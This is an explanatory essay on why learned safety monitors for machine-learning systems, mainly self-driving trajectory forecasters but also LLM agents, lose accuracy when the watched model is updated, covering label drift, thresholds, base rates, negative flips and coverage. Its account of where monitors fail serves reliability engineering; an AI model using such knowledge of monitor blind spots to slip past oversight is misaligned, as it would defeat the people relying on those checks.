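# How Safety Monitors Go Stale When the Model They Watch Improves

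## What a safety monitor takes from the model it watches

A safety monitor is a program that runs alongside a machine-learning model and raises an alarm when the model is likely to make a mistake that could do harm. The watched model, called the predictor, might find pedestrians in a camera image, steer a robot arm or write text. Engineers add monitors because testing before release leaves gaps. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) gives the reasons: a neural network learns from examples, so there is no written specification to check it against, nobody can test every input it will meet, and it can give wrong answers with high confidence.

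Many monitors are learned models too. An engineer runs one version of the predictor on a set of cases, fits the monitor to the outcomes, and picks an alarm threshold. When a better version of the predictor arrives, the old monitor may stay in place. It is stale if its measured performance no longer holds on the new predictor. A monitor's risk of going stale depends on how much it took from the old predictor.

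### A forecaster and its monitor

Some self-driving cars have a trajectory forecaster. Several times a second, it uses a map and the recent movements of nearby vehicles and pedestrians to predict where each is likely to go over the next few seconds. A planner uses these predictions to choose the car's path.

Many wrong forecasts do no harm. *Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a vehicle that an autonomous car's forecaster expects to stay in its lane. The forecast is equally wrong whether the vehicle turns into the car's path or away from it, but only the first turn creates a problem for the planner, so the monitor doesn't need to report the second. For this car, a failure is a wrong forecast that leaves the planned path more dangerous than the planner estimated.

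When the monitor raises an alarm, the car switches to a cautious fallback. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), the fallback keeps to the lane conservatively and slows down. In *AutoAgent0* (2026), the car brakes conservatively when no candidate path passes its checks, but this braking doesn't have the same assurance as a checked path. A false alarm therefore delays the car and replaces a good plan with one that has weaker guarantees.

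### Four kinds of monitor

The most direct design is a failure classifier. *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (Rahman, Corke and Dayoub, 2021) describes training a second network to distinguish cases where the predictor succeeded from cases where it failed, then running it alongside the predictor. One system in the survey takes a small drone's camera image and the apparent motion between frames, and predicts whether the drone will fail to navigate safely. For the car, engineers would replay recorded drives, compare each forecast with what the other vehicles then did, and mark the harmful errors. Those marks record one forecaster's errors, and some of them can be wrong for a new forecaster.

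An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector needs no record of mistakes. It looks for inputs unlike the data on which the predictor was trained, on the theory that unfamiliar inputs are where predictors go wrong. De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis (2026), in *Forecasting the Past*, built one for car forecasters. They keep the forecaster's encoder, the part that turns a scene into a list of numbers called features, and freeze it. They cut each vehicle's observed past into two halves and train a new decoder to predict the second half from the features of the first. On the road the second half has already happened, so the monitor can compute the decoder's loss $\mathcal{L}_{past}$ on the spot. The score is the size of the loss's gradient with respect to $h_L$, the input to the decoder's last layer:

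$$S = \lVert \nabla_{h_L} \mathcal{L}_{past} \rVert_2$$

The score measures how much the network's internal representation of the scene would have to change to fit what the vehicle actually did. That representation is built from the forecaster's features, so if the encoder is replaced, the decoder receives inputs it was not trained on.

An activation probe reads the same internal signals with a simpler tool, a small classifier, often linear, that multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026), a paper on monitoring driving models, lists a probe that reads a robot policy's activations to judge how far along its task is. A probe for the car could depend on the forecaster for both its labels, taken from harmful misses as in a failure classifier, and its inputs, taken from the hidden layers. Ferreira and colleagues find that the best layer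 and method vary by dataset, with no settled guidance on which to choose. An update to the forecaster can also change the activations while the probe's weights stay fixed.

The remaining design reads only inputs and outputs. For the car, it would judge whether the forecast fits the scene; for a language model, it would read the prompt and the reply. Such a monitor still runs when someone swaps the predictor, so it is independent as software. But it still judges the predictor's outputs, usually against a standard of normal that also comes from the predictor. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (Guo and Su, 2026) presents a closely related monitor with the same dependence. It watches only the stream of forecast errors as the true positions come in, and Guo and Su describe it as agnostic to the choice of forecaster. Yet it compares that stream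 with a reference pattern of normal errors, which they learn from the forecaster's training data. They also warn that the variance of the deviation it measures may differ substantially from one forecaster to another, and suggest an optional rescaling to make the alarm threshold easier to choose.

The detector that Farid and colleagues propose relies about as little on past data as a monitor can, and it has no stored labels to go out of date. The current forecaster predicts a range of possible futures, each scored by how bad it would be for the car, and the alarm sounds if what the car then observes scores near the top of that range or above it. Because the alarm's threshold depends on the forecaster's own predictions, a forecaster that spreads its probability over every possible future will seldom trigger it.

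The table lists what each kind of monitor usually inherits. It includes "visited situations" because a forecaster that steers the car also determines which scenes end up in the logs. If it makes the car hang back at merges, the logs will hold few tight merges. In the simulator test in *Forecasting the Past*, for example, the monitor learned what normal driving looks like from 10,000 collision-free episodes, all produced by the driving policy it was monitoring.

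| Monitor | Labels | Visited situations | Features | Threshold | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure classifier | The predictor's past errors | The predictor's, if it was steering during collection | Often its own, learned from raw inputs | Set on scores for the old predictor's cases | The old predictor's failures |
| OOD detector on features | None | The predictor's, if it was steering during collection | The predictor's | Set on scores computed from the old features | Independent if it asks "unusual?", the old predictor's failures if it asks "wrong?" |
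| Activation probe | Usually the predictor's past errors | The predictor's, if it was steering during collection | The predictor's | Set on scores computed from the old activations | The old predictor's failures |
| Input-output classifier | Usually judgements of the predictor's past outputs | The predictor's, if it was steering during collection | No internal signals, but it reads the predictor's outputs | Set on scores for the old outputs | The old predictor's outputs and failures |

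### Scores, thresholds and error rates

A monitor gives each case a score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Suppose the car's monitor has scored 1,000 recorded scenes, and the forecaster failed harmfully in 50 of them.

| | Forecast fails | Forecast harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| No alarm | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of the predictor's failures that the monitor flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless scenes that it flags, here 95 of 950, or 10%. Precision is the share of alarms that are real failures, here 40 of 135, or about 30%. About seven in ten alarms are false despite the 10% false-alarm rate, because harmless scenes outnumber failures nineteen to one.

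AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless case, with ties counting half. It does not use the alarm threshold. If we had only the table, where every scene scores either "alarm" or "no alarm", the failure would score higher with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and the two would tie with probability 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26. The AUROC would be 0.72 + 0.13 = 0.85, compared with 0.5 for a coin toss. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the ranking or the AUROC, but if the constant is large enough, every scene sets off the alarm. A monitor can therefore keep a good AUROC through an update while its old threshold becomes useless.

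The definition of a positive case matters at least as much. On Shifts, a public set of driving scenes, De Vita and colleagues report an AUROC of 71.0%, against 56.8% for the best earlier method. The positives in that test were scenes with conditions absent from training, such as Ann Arbor, Tel Aviv, rain and snow. The 71.0% therefore measures how well the monitor recognises an unfamiliar city or unfamiliar weather, not how many bad forecasts it would catch. In their simulator, the positives were collisions, and the monitor's score one second before impact gave an AUROC of 96.1% at intersections and 95.8% at roundabouts.

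A third test, on the Argoverse driving dataset, shows how much such a score can depend on the particular forecaster. De Vita and colleagues removed one type of manoeuvre at a time from the training data, trained a new forecaster on the rest, and tested whether the monitor detected the missing manoeuvre. The AUROCs ranged from 70.3% to 79.2%, but the unfamiliar manoeuvres often had smaller gradients than the familiar ones, the reverse of the pattern the method relies on. De Vita and colleagues suspect that training failed to converge because they had removed so much data.

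### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, which the AAAI conference published in 2023, separate two things a monitor could aim at. Write $f$ for the predictor and $\Omega(x)$ for the correct answer on input $x$. The scope of the predictor is the set of inputs it gets right:

$$\mathcal{D}_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\}$$

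An input outside that set is out-of-model-scope, even if it looks ordinary. The perfect monitor, $m_f^*$, flags exactly those inputs. A perfect OOD detector, $m^*$, flags every input outside the training distribution, and its definition does not depend on $f$.

Detecting unfamiliar inputs is different from detecting wrong forecasts. Suppose the forecaster never trained on snow, but it correctly predicts the motion of an orderly line of traffic on a snowy road. An OOD detector slows the car unnecessarily. If the forecast is wrong because another driver runs a red light at a familiar junction on a dry day, the detector raises no alarm.

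It is also unclear where a distribution ends. Guérin and colleagues brightened the test photographs of CIFAR10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, in three steps, and one network's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. Someone has to choose the step at which the images count as out-of-distribution, whereas whether the network was right about a given image is a matter of fact, at least where people can agree on the label.

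In their main experiment, the researchers measured how many of a network's errors a perfect OOD detector would catch. They used three image datasets as familiar data: CIFAR10, CIFAR100 (the same kind of photographs in 100 classes) and SVHN (house numbers). They paired each with nine unfamiliar sets. Three contained classes the network had never learned, three contained the familiar test images after brightening, blurring or pixelating, and three contained adversarial images, which an attacker alters slightly to force an error. With two network architectures, DenseNet and ResNet, that made 54 scenarios. The researchers could simulate a perfect detector because they knew which images were familiar.

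OOD detection should do best on images from unknown classes, but across 18 such scenarios its median recall of the network's errors was below 93%. The errors it missed were all on familiar-looking images. Recall was even lower on distorted and adversarial images, and precision also fell because the networks classified many of the unfamiliar images correctly.

The brightness figures show where the losses come from. The network makes about 630 errors on 10,000 original images and 4,480 on copies of the same images at the third brightness level. A perfect OOD detector flags all the bright copies and none of the originals, so its precision and recall at detecting OOD images are both 100%. At detecting the network's errors, its recall is 88% (4,480 of 5,110) and its precision is 45% (4,480 of 10,000). The perfect benchmark score creates the false impression of safety that Guérin and colleagues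 warn about, since the detector misses all of the roughly 630 errors on the original images.

Their set-up may even make OOD detection look more useful than it would be on the road, because unfamiliar images make up a large part of each test and should be rarer in real driving. If 1% of scenes were novel, and the predictor failed on all of those and on 6.3% of the rest, a perfect OOD detector would catch 10 of the about 72 failures per thousand scenes, a recall of 14%.

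The researchers also compared six real monitors under both definitions, and the rankings differed. Outside-the-Box, which draws boxes around the feature values seen in training and rejects anything outside them, had clearly the highest recall for the network's errors but did not stand out at spotting unfamiliar images. Anyone choosing a monitor by its OOD results could have passed over the one that caught the most errors. The tests used small-image classifiers, which operate in very different conditions from a car in traffic. Monitors that needed a threshold were also given the one with the best F1 score (a balance of precision and recall), which nobody could pick in advance on the road. Neither limitation affects the argument about the perfect detector, which requires only a predictor that sometimes fails on familiar inputs and sometimes succeeds on unfamiliar ones.

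A monitor that reads the predictor's internals doesn't always beat one that looks for strange inputs. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up co-written by Guérin, tested both kinds on a network that finds runways in images from a landing aircraft. The paper reports results as shares of all images, which are converted here to recall and false-alarm rate. On 2,212 ordinary test images, of which the network got about 20% wrong, each monitor caught about a fifth of the failures. The internal monitor had a false-alarm rate of 8%, compared with 19% for the OOD monitor, which checked simple image properties such as brightness. Under the heaviest artificial noise, the internal monitor caught only 6% of the failures, while the OOD monitor caught all of them because it rejected every image. In medium fog, the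 OOD monitor flagged 76% of the images the network got wrong and 79% of those it got right, so it was detecting the fog rather than the network's errors.

Dario and colleagues recommend running both, with the OOD check first, and theory supports keeping the two signals separate. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (2023) proves that when a system must deal with both problems, the best rule for rejecting inputs has to trade off catching misclassified cases against telling familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. OOD detection is therefore still useful as a tool, but Dario and colleagues judged every monitor against whether the runway network was wrong.

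That standard makes the monitor specific to one version of the model. If another network $f'$ replaces $f$, with a different architecture or just different weights, Guérin and colleagues expect its scope and its ideal monitor to differ. Their advice for training better monitors also depends on the version. Before fitting the monitor, they drop the training images that the predictor misclassifies, which would be a different set for another network. For their ResNet on CIFAR10, they dropped 127 of 50,000 images. This method raised the average recall of Outside-the-Box from 0.75 to 0.77, while its rounded precision stayed at 0.68.

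Suppose the car gets a new forecaster, trained on the same drives as the old one, that handles merging lorries better and cyclists slightly worse. The ideal OOD detector stays the same because the training data are the same. But the ideal failure monitor has to stop flagging the lorry scenes that the new forecaster gets right and start flagging the cyclist scenes that it gets wrong.

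## How old failure labels become wrong

A failure classifier learns from labels that describe how one forecaster did on each recorded scene. When a better forecaster replaces it, the recordings stay the same, but some labels can become wrong. The new forecaster may correctly predict a scene that the old one got wrong, or it may fail on a scene that the old one handled.

### Where a forecast monitor's labels come from

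Sun, Jia and Dragan (2021), in *On complementing end-to-end human behavior predictors with planning*, built a classifier of this kind for a car with two forecasters. One is a neural network trained directly on recorded traffic, which does better in ordinary scenes. The other assumes that drivers want to make progress, keep to their lane and avoid collisions, and it does better in unusual scenes. The classifier uses the scene and the network's forecast to determine when to switch to the other forecaster.

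A program labels the forecasts automatically. It measures the average distance between predicted and actual positions, and marks a forecast as bad if this error is more than two standard deviations above the training-set mean. In one test, the network's average error was 2.96 metres when cars used roundabout exits it had never trained on. Using the classifier's advice cut the error to 0.68 metres, compared with 0.80 for the second forecaster alone. The classifier's 85% accuracy is weaker evidence. At most a fifth of any set of numbers can be more than two standard deviations above the mean, so a classifier that never raised an alarm would be right on at least 80% of the training scenes.

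Sun and colleagues found that the classifier had learned to recognize signs of a bad forecast, such as leaving the road or running through a stop sign. These signs apply to any forecaster, so some of what the classifier learned should still apply after an update. They also propose using the second forecaster's output as extra training data for the network, which would change the network's errors. They do not discuss relabelling the scenes or retraining the classifier afterwards.

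Relabelling would be cheap in that case, because the engineer could run the new forecaster over the same recordings. It is harder when "failure" means that the car drove badly. Nakamura, Tian and Bajcsy (2024), in *Not All Errors Are Made Equal*, define failures by regret, a measure of how poor the car's action looks in hindsight. Write $h$ for what the other road users actually did, $\hat a$ for the action the car took, and $P(a \mid h)$ for the probability that the car's planner would choose action $a$ if it had known $h$. Regret at one moment is then

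$$\text{Reg} = \max_a P(a \mid h) - P(\hat a \mid h)$$

In one example, the forecaster expected a stopped truck to pull away, and the car changed lanes and collided, for a regret of 0.56. An aggressive swerve to avoid traffic at an intersection had a regret of 0.34.

Nakamura and colleagues ran the car through 96 simulated 20-second scenes and counted the 20 with the highest regret as failures. Only 35% of these were also among the 20 scenes with the largest forecast errors, so defining failure by forecast error instead would have replaced most of the scenes labeled as failures. Engineers can't update regret labels by replaying the logs, because a different forecast would have changed how the car acted and how other drivers responded. They have to run the scenes again, in a simulator or on the road.

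The researchers set 20 scenes aside for testing and fine-tuned their forecaster on the 20 highest-regret scenes among the rest. On the three high-regret test scenes, average regret fell by 53% and collision cost by 65%. Three scenes are too few to estimate the size of the improvement precisely. Still, a monitor that had learned from the same 20 scenes would keep flagging similar ones, even though the forecaster now handles them better. The paper suggests that failure sets like this one could inform runtime monitors, but it doesn't discuss how fine-tuning affects the labels.

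Both labelling rules also define failure relative to the forecaster's own errors. The first always labels the worst 20 of 96 scenes as failures, however good the forecaster is. The second sets its cut-off two standard deviations above the mean error, so the cut-off changes with the forecaster's errors. If an update reduces both the mean and the standard deviation from 0.5 metres to 0.3, the cut-off drops from 1.5 metres to 0.9, and a 1.2-metre error that was acceptable before the update is now labelled bad. To find out whether an update has reduced failures, an engineer has to hold the cut-off fixed.

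Some monitors avoid stored failure labels. In *Failure Detection for Motion Prediction of Autonomous Driving*, Shao, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained several copies of a forecaster and used the uncertainty in their combined predictions as the alarm score. The score was generally higher when the forecaster misjudged whether a vehicle would go straight, turn or stop. A new forecaster produces new scores, though the engineer must still choose a threshold for them. Shao and colleagues call the approach promising but advise caution. One reason for caution is that the detector of Farid and colleagues, which also relies on the current forecasts, flagged every scene when Nakamura and colleagues ran it on their 96 scenes. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the simulated drivers behaved too differently from the real ones in the forecaster's training data.

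### Ten thousand scenes and two forecasters

Suppose the old forecaster fails harmfully on 1,000 of 10,000 recorded scenes, and the new one fails on 300 by the same fixed standard. The old forecaster also fails on 240 of those 300 scenes but gets the other 60 right.

| | New forecaster fails | New forecaster is right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old forecaster failed | 240 | 760 | 1,000 |
| Old forecaster was right | 60 | 8,940 | 9,000 |
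| Total | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

A monitor that reproduced the old labels perfectly from the raw scene alone would flag the same 1,000 scenes after the update as before. Its precision and recall would both have been 100% for the old forecaster. For the new one, 240 of its 1,000 alarms would be real, a precision of 24%. It would catch 240 of the 300 failures, a recall of 80%, and flag 760 of the 9,700 harmless scenes, a false-alarm rate of 7.8%.

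Of the 10,000 old labels, 820 are now wrong. Most of these are for scenes that set off the alarm, where 760 of 1,000 labels are wrong. The old labels are still 91.8% correct overall because most scenes are harmless under both forecasters.

Let $a$ be the number of failures that the two forecasters share, $b$ the number of new failures, $c$ the number of old failures that the update fixed, and $N$ the number of scenes. For this monitor,

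$$\text{precision} = \frac{a}{a+c}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{a}{a+b}, \qquad \text{false-alarm rate} = \frac{c}{N-a-b}$$

The fixes lower the monitor's precision, and the new failures lower its recall. If an update fixed 760 scenes and broke none, the car would brake needlessly in those scenes, but the monitor would still catch every remaining failure. New failures are more dangerous because the monitor misses them, and the same number of them lowers recall more as the forecaster improves and fewer old failures remain. If the new forecaster had 60 new failures and only 40 old ones, recall would be 40%.

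Researchers who study model updates call the 60 scenes "negative flips" and the 760 scenes "positive flips". *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines the negative flip rate as the share of all cases that go from right to wrong, which here is 0.6%. Even a rate this low can lower a monitor's recall by a fifth, because recall is calculated over the 300 failures, which include these 60, rather than over all 10,000 scenes.

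### When failures only become rarer

Precision can fall after an update even if the monitor is as good as it ever was. If $r$ is recall, $f$ is the false-alarm rate and $\pi$ is the share of cases on which the predictor fails, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

The numerator is the share of all cases that are failures the monitor flags, and the denominator adds the harmless cases it flags. With recall fixed at 90% and the false-alarm rate at 5%, 10,000 cases give these results:

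| Failure rate | Failures flagged | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 3% | 270 | 485 | 36% |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% |

As the model improves, the base-rate effect makes a larger share of the monitor's alarms false. There are fewer failures to catch, but the number of false alarms hardly changes because nearly all cases were already harmless.

The perfect monitor in the previous example had no false alarms on the old forecaster. With $f = 0$, the formula gives a precision of 100% at any failure rate above zero, so the monitor's fall to 24% came entirely from the changed labels. An imperfect monitor loses precision both because failures become rarer and because the labels change. Suppose a monitor flagged 90% of the old forecaster's failures and 5% of its successes, and that within each of those groups its alarms are independent of whether the new forecaster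 gets the scene right. It raises 1,350 alarms both before and after the update. Before the update, 900 of them were real, a precision of 67%. If failures had only become rarer, precision would now be 36%. But the changed labels also lower the monitor's recall to 73% and raise its false-alarm rate to 11.7%, so only 219 alarms are real and precision is 16%.

An engineer can tell whether failures have become rarer or the labels have changed by measuring recall and the false-alarm rate on the new predictor. If both have held and only precision has dropped, failures have become rarer, and relabelling the scenes won't restore the old precision. The engineer can then accept more false alarms for each real one, raise the threshold and miss more failures, or build a monitor that better separates failures from successes. If the monitor reads only raw inputs and the scenes are the same, a change in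 recall or the false-alarm rate means that the labels have changed and the monitor needs new ones.

### New failures in real updates

Measurements on real models show that new failures like these 60 are common even when a model improves. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) points out that, even without new data, a network with a different architecture can have a lower error rate and still misclassify samples that the old network got right.

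Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for negative flips, which are questions that a model answered correctly before an update and incorrectly after it. They studied openly available language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, including Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma. One of their examples is a school arithmetic problem about the weekly earnings of Judy, who teaches 5 classes each weekday and 8 on Saturday, each with 15 students who pay $15. Qwen2.5 correctly answered $7,425. Its successor, Qwen3, answered $2,925, which is what she would earn if she taught 5 classes in total from Monday to Friday and 8 on Saturday.

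Across five updates within a model family, the new model failed 10 to 17 of the 43 to 125 problems that the old model had solved in HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. That is at least 8% in every update. In MBPP, a larger set of the same kind, it failed 17 to 40 of the 121 to 296 problems that the old model had solved. Each model answered each problem only once, so some of these differences may be borderline cases that would have changed on another attempt. The models are also small by current standards, and Sheng and Lu turned off reasoning in the only one that had a reasoning mode.

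Sheng and Lu found that the old model's low confidence explains only part of the pattern of new failures, and less of it on harder tasks. A monitor therefore can't allow for all new failures in advance by also flagging the old model's low-confidence answers. They then tried to predict the flips using both models. On multiple-choice questions and simpler maths, the new model's confidence was the best predictor. On harder maths and code, comparing the probabilities that the two versions gave to the same text helped more often. No signal was best for every update, and all of them require the new model's output, so nobody can compute them before the new model exists.

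### Monitors that learn which tasks are hard

A language-model agent works through a task in many steps, calling tools and reading the results. Its operator wants to know early whether a run will fail. A monitor can appear good at predicting this because it has learned from the old failure labels which tasks the old model found hard.

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two bugs in Django, a web framework. An agent fixed one of them in nine attempts out of ten, and the other in one out of ten. Suppose a monitor ignores what happens in the run and scores every attempt with its task's failure rate, 0.1 for the easy bug and 0.9 for the hard one. Its AUROC is 0.90 over all 20 attempts, but only 0.50 between attempts at the same bug, no better than a coin toss, because those attempts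 all get the same score.

Benchmarks usually pool runs from many tasks. The AUROC then splits into two parts,

$$A_{\text{pool}} = w\,A_{\text{within}} + (1-w)\,A_{\text{cross}}$$

where $A_{\text{within}}$ compares failed and successful runs by the same model on the same task, $A_{\text{cross}}$ compares the rest, and $w$ is the share of comparisons of the same-task kind. In the study's main datasets, $w$ was below 0.07%, so the pooled figure contains almost no information about whether a monitor can tell a bad run from a good one.

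The largest dataset has about 80,000 runs of a coding agent with three Llama-3 models. A score based only on how often the same model had failed the task on other attempts reached a pooled AUROC of 0.945. A monitor given the first five turns of a run reached a pooled AUROC of 0.686 and a within-task AUROC of 0.543. On another dataset, EarlyEval, a released early-warning system, reached up to 0.72 before the agent had taken a single step, when only the task was available to it. Monitors improved later in a run. From their replays on one dataset, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues estimate that stopping runs early would be worthwhile only once within-task AUROC reached about 0.84 to 0.93.

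The study applied one model's difficulty estimates to another model, with mixed results, but didn't test whether estimates stay useful across successive versions of the same model. Two models' success rates on the same 500 software tasks had a correlation of 0.863. With a fixed budget of 2 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes), one model solved about 167 tasks when they were ranked by the other's successes, compared with 53 when it took them in rotation. In another test, the researchers used the Llama-3 results to choose tasks for Qwen3-Coder-480B. It solved 46.1 tasks on average, fewer than the 52.5 it solved when they started with no difficulty estimates. The agent software differed there as well as the model, so the model may not be the only cause.

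An update could make many labels false even if it left the order of difficulty unchanged. Suppose a new model fixes the harder Django bug in eight attempts out of ten and the easier one every time. A monitor that ranks by difficulty keeps a good AUROC because the harder bug is still harder. But if the monitor still raises an alarm on every attempt at that bug, eight in ten of those alarms are now false.

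A more capable model may also leave a monitor with little other information to use. Across 17 models, within-task AUROC tended to be lower for stronger models (rank correlation −0.662). It was 0.832 for the weakest model, and 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. The models differ in more than strength, and Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues treat this as an association.

### People who learned the old errors

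People also learn which errors a system makes, and improving the system can make that knowledge wrong. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues studied this with a game in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), and also describe the game in a shorter workshop paper, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019). Paid online workers had to decide whether objects were defective, and an AI assistant called Marvin recommended an answer each time. Workers could accept the recommendation, earning 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 if it was wrong, or pass the object to a perfect solver and earn nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so a worker who always accepted would break even on average. Workers could make money only by learning when Marvin was wrong, for example on objects that were both blue and square.

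After 75 of the 150 rounds, the researchers replaced Marvin with a version that was right 85% of the time. For some workers, the new version's errors stayed within the old pattern, such as objects that were small as well as blue and square. These teams did better than teams with no update. Other workers got an equally accurate version that made mistakes on objects the old Marvin had got right. These teams did worse than teams that kept the less accurate Marvin, because they had to learn the errors again. They could do this because the game showed them the result of every decision, but a monitor with fixed weights keeps the old pattern until someone retrains it.

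Bansal and colleagues measure the compatibility of an update by the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model also gets right. For three tasks, they trained one classifier on 200 examples and another on 5,000. For a logistic regression model predicting which patients would die in hospital, the larger training set raised AUROC from 0.68 to 0.77, but compatibility was only 40%. In the other comparisons, compatibility ranged from 53% to 76%.

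Their remedy is to change what the new model minimises in training. If $h_1$ is the old model, $h_2$ the new one, $y$ the right answer for input $x$, and $L$ the usual training loss, the new loss is

$$L_c = L(x,y,h_2) + \lambda_c \, \mathbb{1}[h_1(x)=y] \, L(x,y,h_2)$$

The bracketed term is 1 when the old model was right and 0 otherwise. With $\lambda_c = 1$, the loss for a poor prediction is therefore twice as large on cases the old model got right. As the researchers raised $\lambda_c$, compatibility at first improved with little drop in performance, but further improvements came with larger drops.

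Later researchers have looked for other ways to limit new errors. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) reports that averaging the weights of several new models reduces negative flips as well as combining their predictions does, and only one model has to run. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) deals with language models that developers adapt to a task with a small add-on called an adapter. The method takes the new model's adapter and trains it further, towards the new model's probabilities on tokens it predicts correctly and towards the old model's on the rest. In an update from Llama 1 to Llama 2, this cut negative flips by up to 40%.

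Echterhoff and colleagues also count cases where both models are wrong but give different answers, because users may have learned to work around the old mistake. The failure label stays the same in these cases, but a monitor that reads the predictor's output receives a new wrong answer as input.

For a monitor built on old labels, compatible training protects recall much more than precision. If this training halved the 60 new failures in the 10,000-scene example and changed nothing else, the perfect monitor's recall would rise from 80% to 89%. Precision would stay at 24%, because the 760 scenes that the update fixed would still set off the alarm. Bansal and colleagues also tried a variant that trains the new model to imitate all of the old model's predictions, including the wrong ones. This would keep more of the old labels correct, but only because the new model would repeat mistakes that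 the update could have fixed.

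## Why the failures that remain can be harder to catch

A monitor can catch a smaller share of failures after an update even if it never learned anything from the old predictor. For example, an emergency brake might measure the distance to whatever is in front of the car and stop the car when a collision is close, using the same rules whichever controller is driving. It may nearly always stop the car behind a queue of traffic but seldom stop it for a pedestrian who steps out from between parked vans. The share of accidents it prevents therefore depends on how often the controller creates each kind of danger.

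That share is the monitor's coverage. It resembles recall, but an alarm counts as a success only if the accident doesn't happen, so a correct alarm that comes too late to stop the car lowers coverage. Write $q(x)$ for how often situation $x$ occurs, $p(x)$ for the probability that the predictor fails dangerously in it, and $c(x)$ for the probability that the monitor then prevents the accident. Coverage is

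$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\int p(x)\,c(x)\,q(x)\,dx}{\int p(x)\,q(x)\,dx}$$

The denominator is the rate of would-be accidents, and the numerator is the rate at which the monitor prevents them. Coverage is therefore an average of $c(x)$, weighted most heavily toward the situations where this predictor fails most often. An update that changes $p(x)$ can change the average even if $c(x)$ stays the same in every situation. The monitor that reproduced the old labels in the 10,000-scene example is a special case, with $c(x)=1$ on every scene the old forecaster got wrong and $c(x)=0$ on the rest.

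### Fewer hazards, more accidents

Suppose the emergency brake stops 90% of queue hazards, in which the car is about to run into stationary traffic, and 20% of pedestrian hazards. Over the same distance, an old and a new controller produce these results:

| | Old controller | New controller |
|---|---|---|
| Queue hazards | 80 | 10 |
| Pedestrian hazards | 20 | 30 |
| All hazards | 100 | 40 |
| Hazards the brake stops | 72 + 4 = 76 | 9 + 6 = 15 |
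| Accidents | 24 | 25 |
| Coverage | 76% | 37.5% |

The new controller creates 60% fewer hazards, but the car has one more accident. On average, a queue hazard leads to 0.1 accidents and a pedestrian hazard to 0.8, so avoiding 70 queue hazards prevents 7 accidents, while 10 extra pedestrian hazards add 8. An engineer who assumed that the brake would still miss 24% of hazards would expect 9.6 accidents from the new controller instead of the actual 25.

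Accidents could not have risen without the extra pedestrian hazards. If $n_i$ is the number of hazards of type $i$ and $c_i$ is the share of them that the monitor stops, then

$$\text{accidents} = \sum_i n_i\,(1-c_i)$$

With a fixed monitor, each $c_i$ stays the same, so the sum can rise only if at least one $n_i$ rises. Coverage can fall even if no $n_i$ rises. If the new controller created 10 queue hazards and the same 20 pedestrian hazards as before, the brake would stop 13 of 30, so coverage would drop to 43% while accidents fell from 24 to 17. Lower coverage therefore doesn't prove that the car has become more dangerous. A new controller with 80 queue hazards and only 5 pedestrian hazards would instead raise coverage to 86%.

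This argument works only if the hazard types are narrow. If the new controller drives faster past parked vans, the brake will stop fewer than 20% of pedestrian hazards, and accidents can rise even though the number of pedestrian hazards hasn't. The rule still holds if pedestrian hazards are divided by speed, because the high-speed ones have become more frequent.

### The theory of diverse software

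Reliability engineers faced the same problem when they tried to protect critical systems with two programs, written by separate teams to the same specification. Such a system fails only if both programs fail on the same demand. If each program failed on one demand in a thousand, and the failures were independent, both would fail on only one in a million.

*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reviews why that calculation is wrong. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson collected 27 versions of one program and ran them on a million test cases. Versions failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Groups of three versions, in which two had to be right, were still about ten times as reliable on average as single versions, although some groups were less reliable than some single versions.

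Eckhardt and Lee had offered an explanation the year before, which is that some demands are harder than others. Let $\theta(x)$ be the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on demand $x$. Two programs written independently both fail on that demand with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Averaged over all demands, this gives

$$E[\theta^2] = E[\theta]^2 + \text{Var}(\theta)$$

The variance term is zero only if every demand is equally hard. In a small example from Littlewood and colleagues, a randomly chosen program fails on 0.58% of demands. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on about one demand in 30,000, but they do so on one in 270. When one program fails, the demand is probably hard, so the other program is more likely to fail too.

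Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs that teams develop by different methods, so that each method has its own hard demands:

$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B] + \text{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B)$$

The covariance is negative if the demands that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. Two programs built with such methods would fail together less often than if they failed independently. Littlewood and colleagues accept that this is possible but see no way to justify assuming it in a real project.

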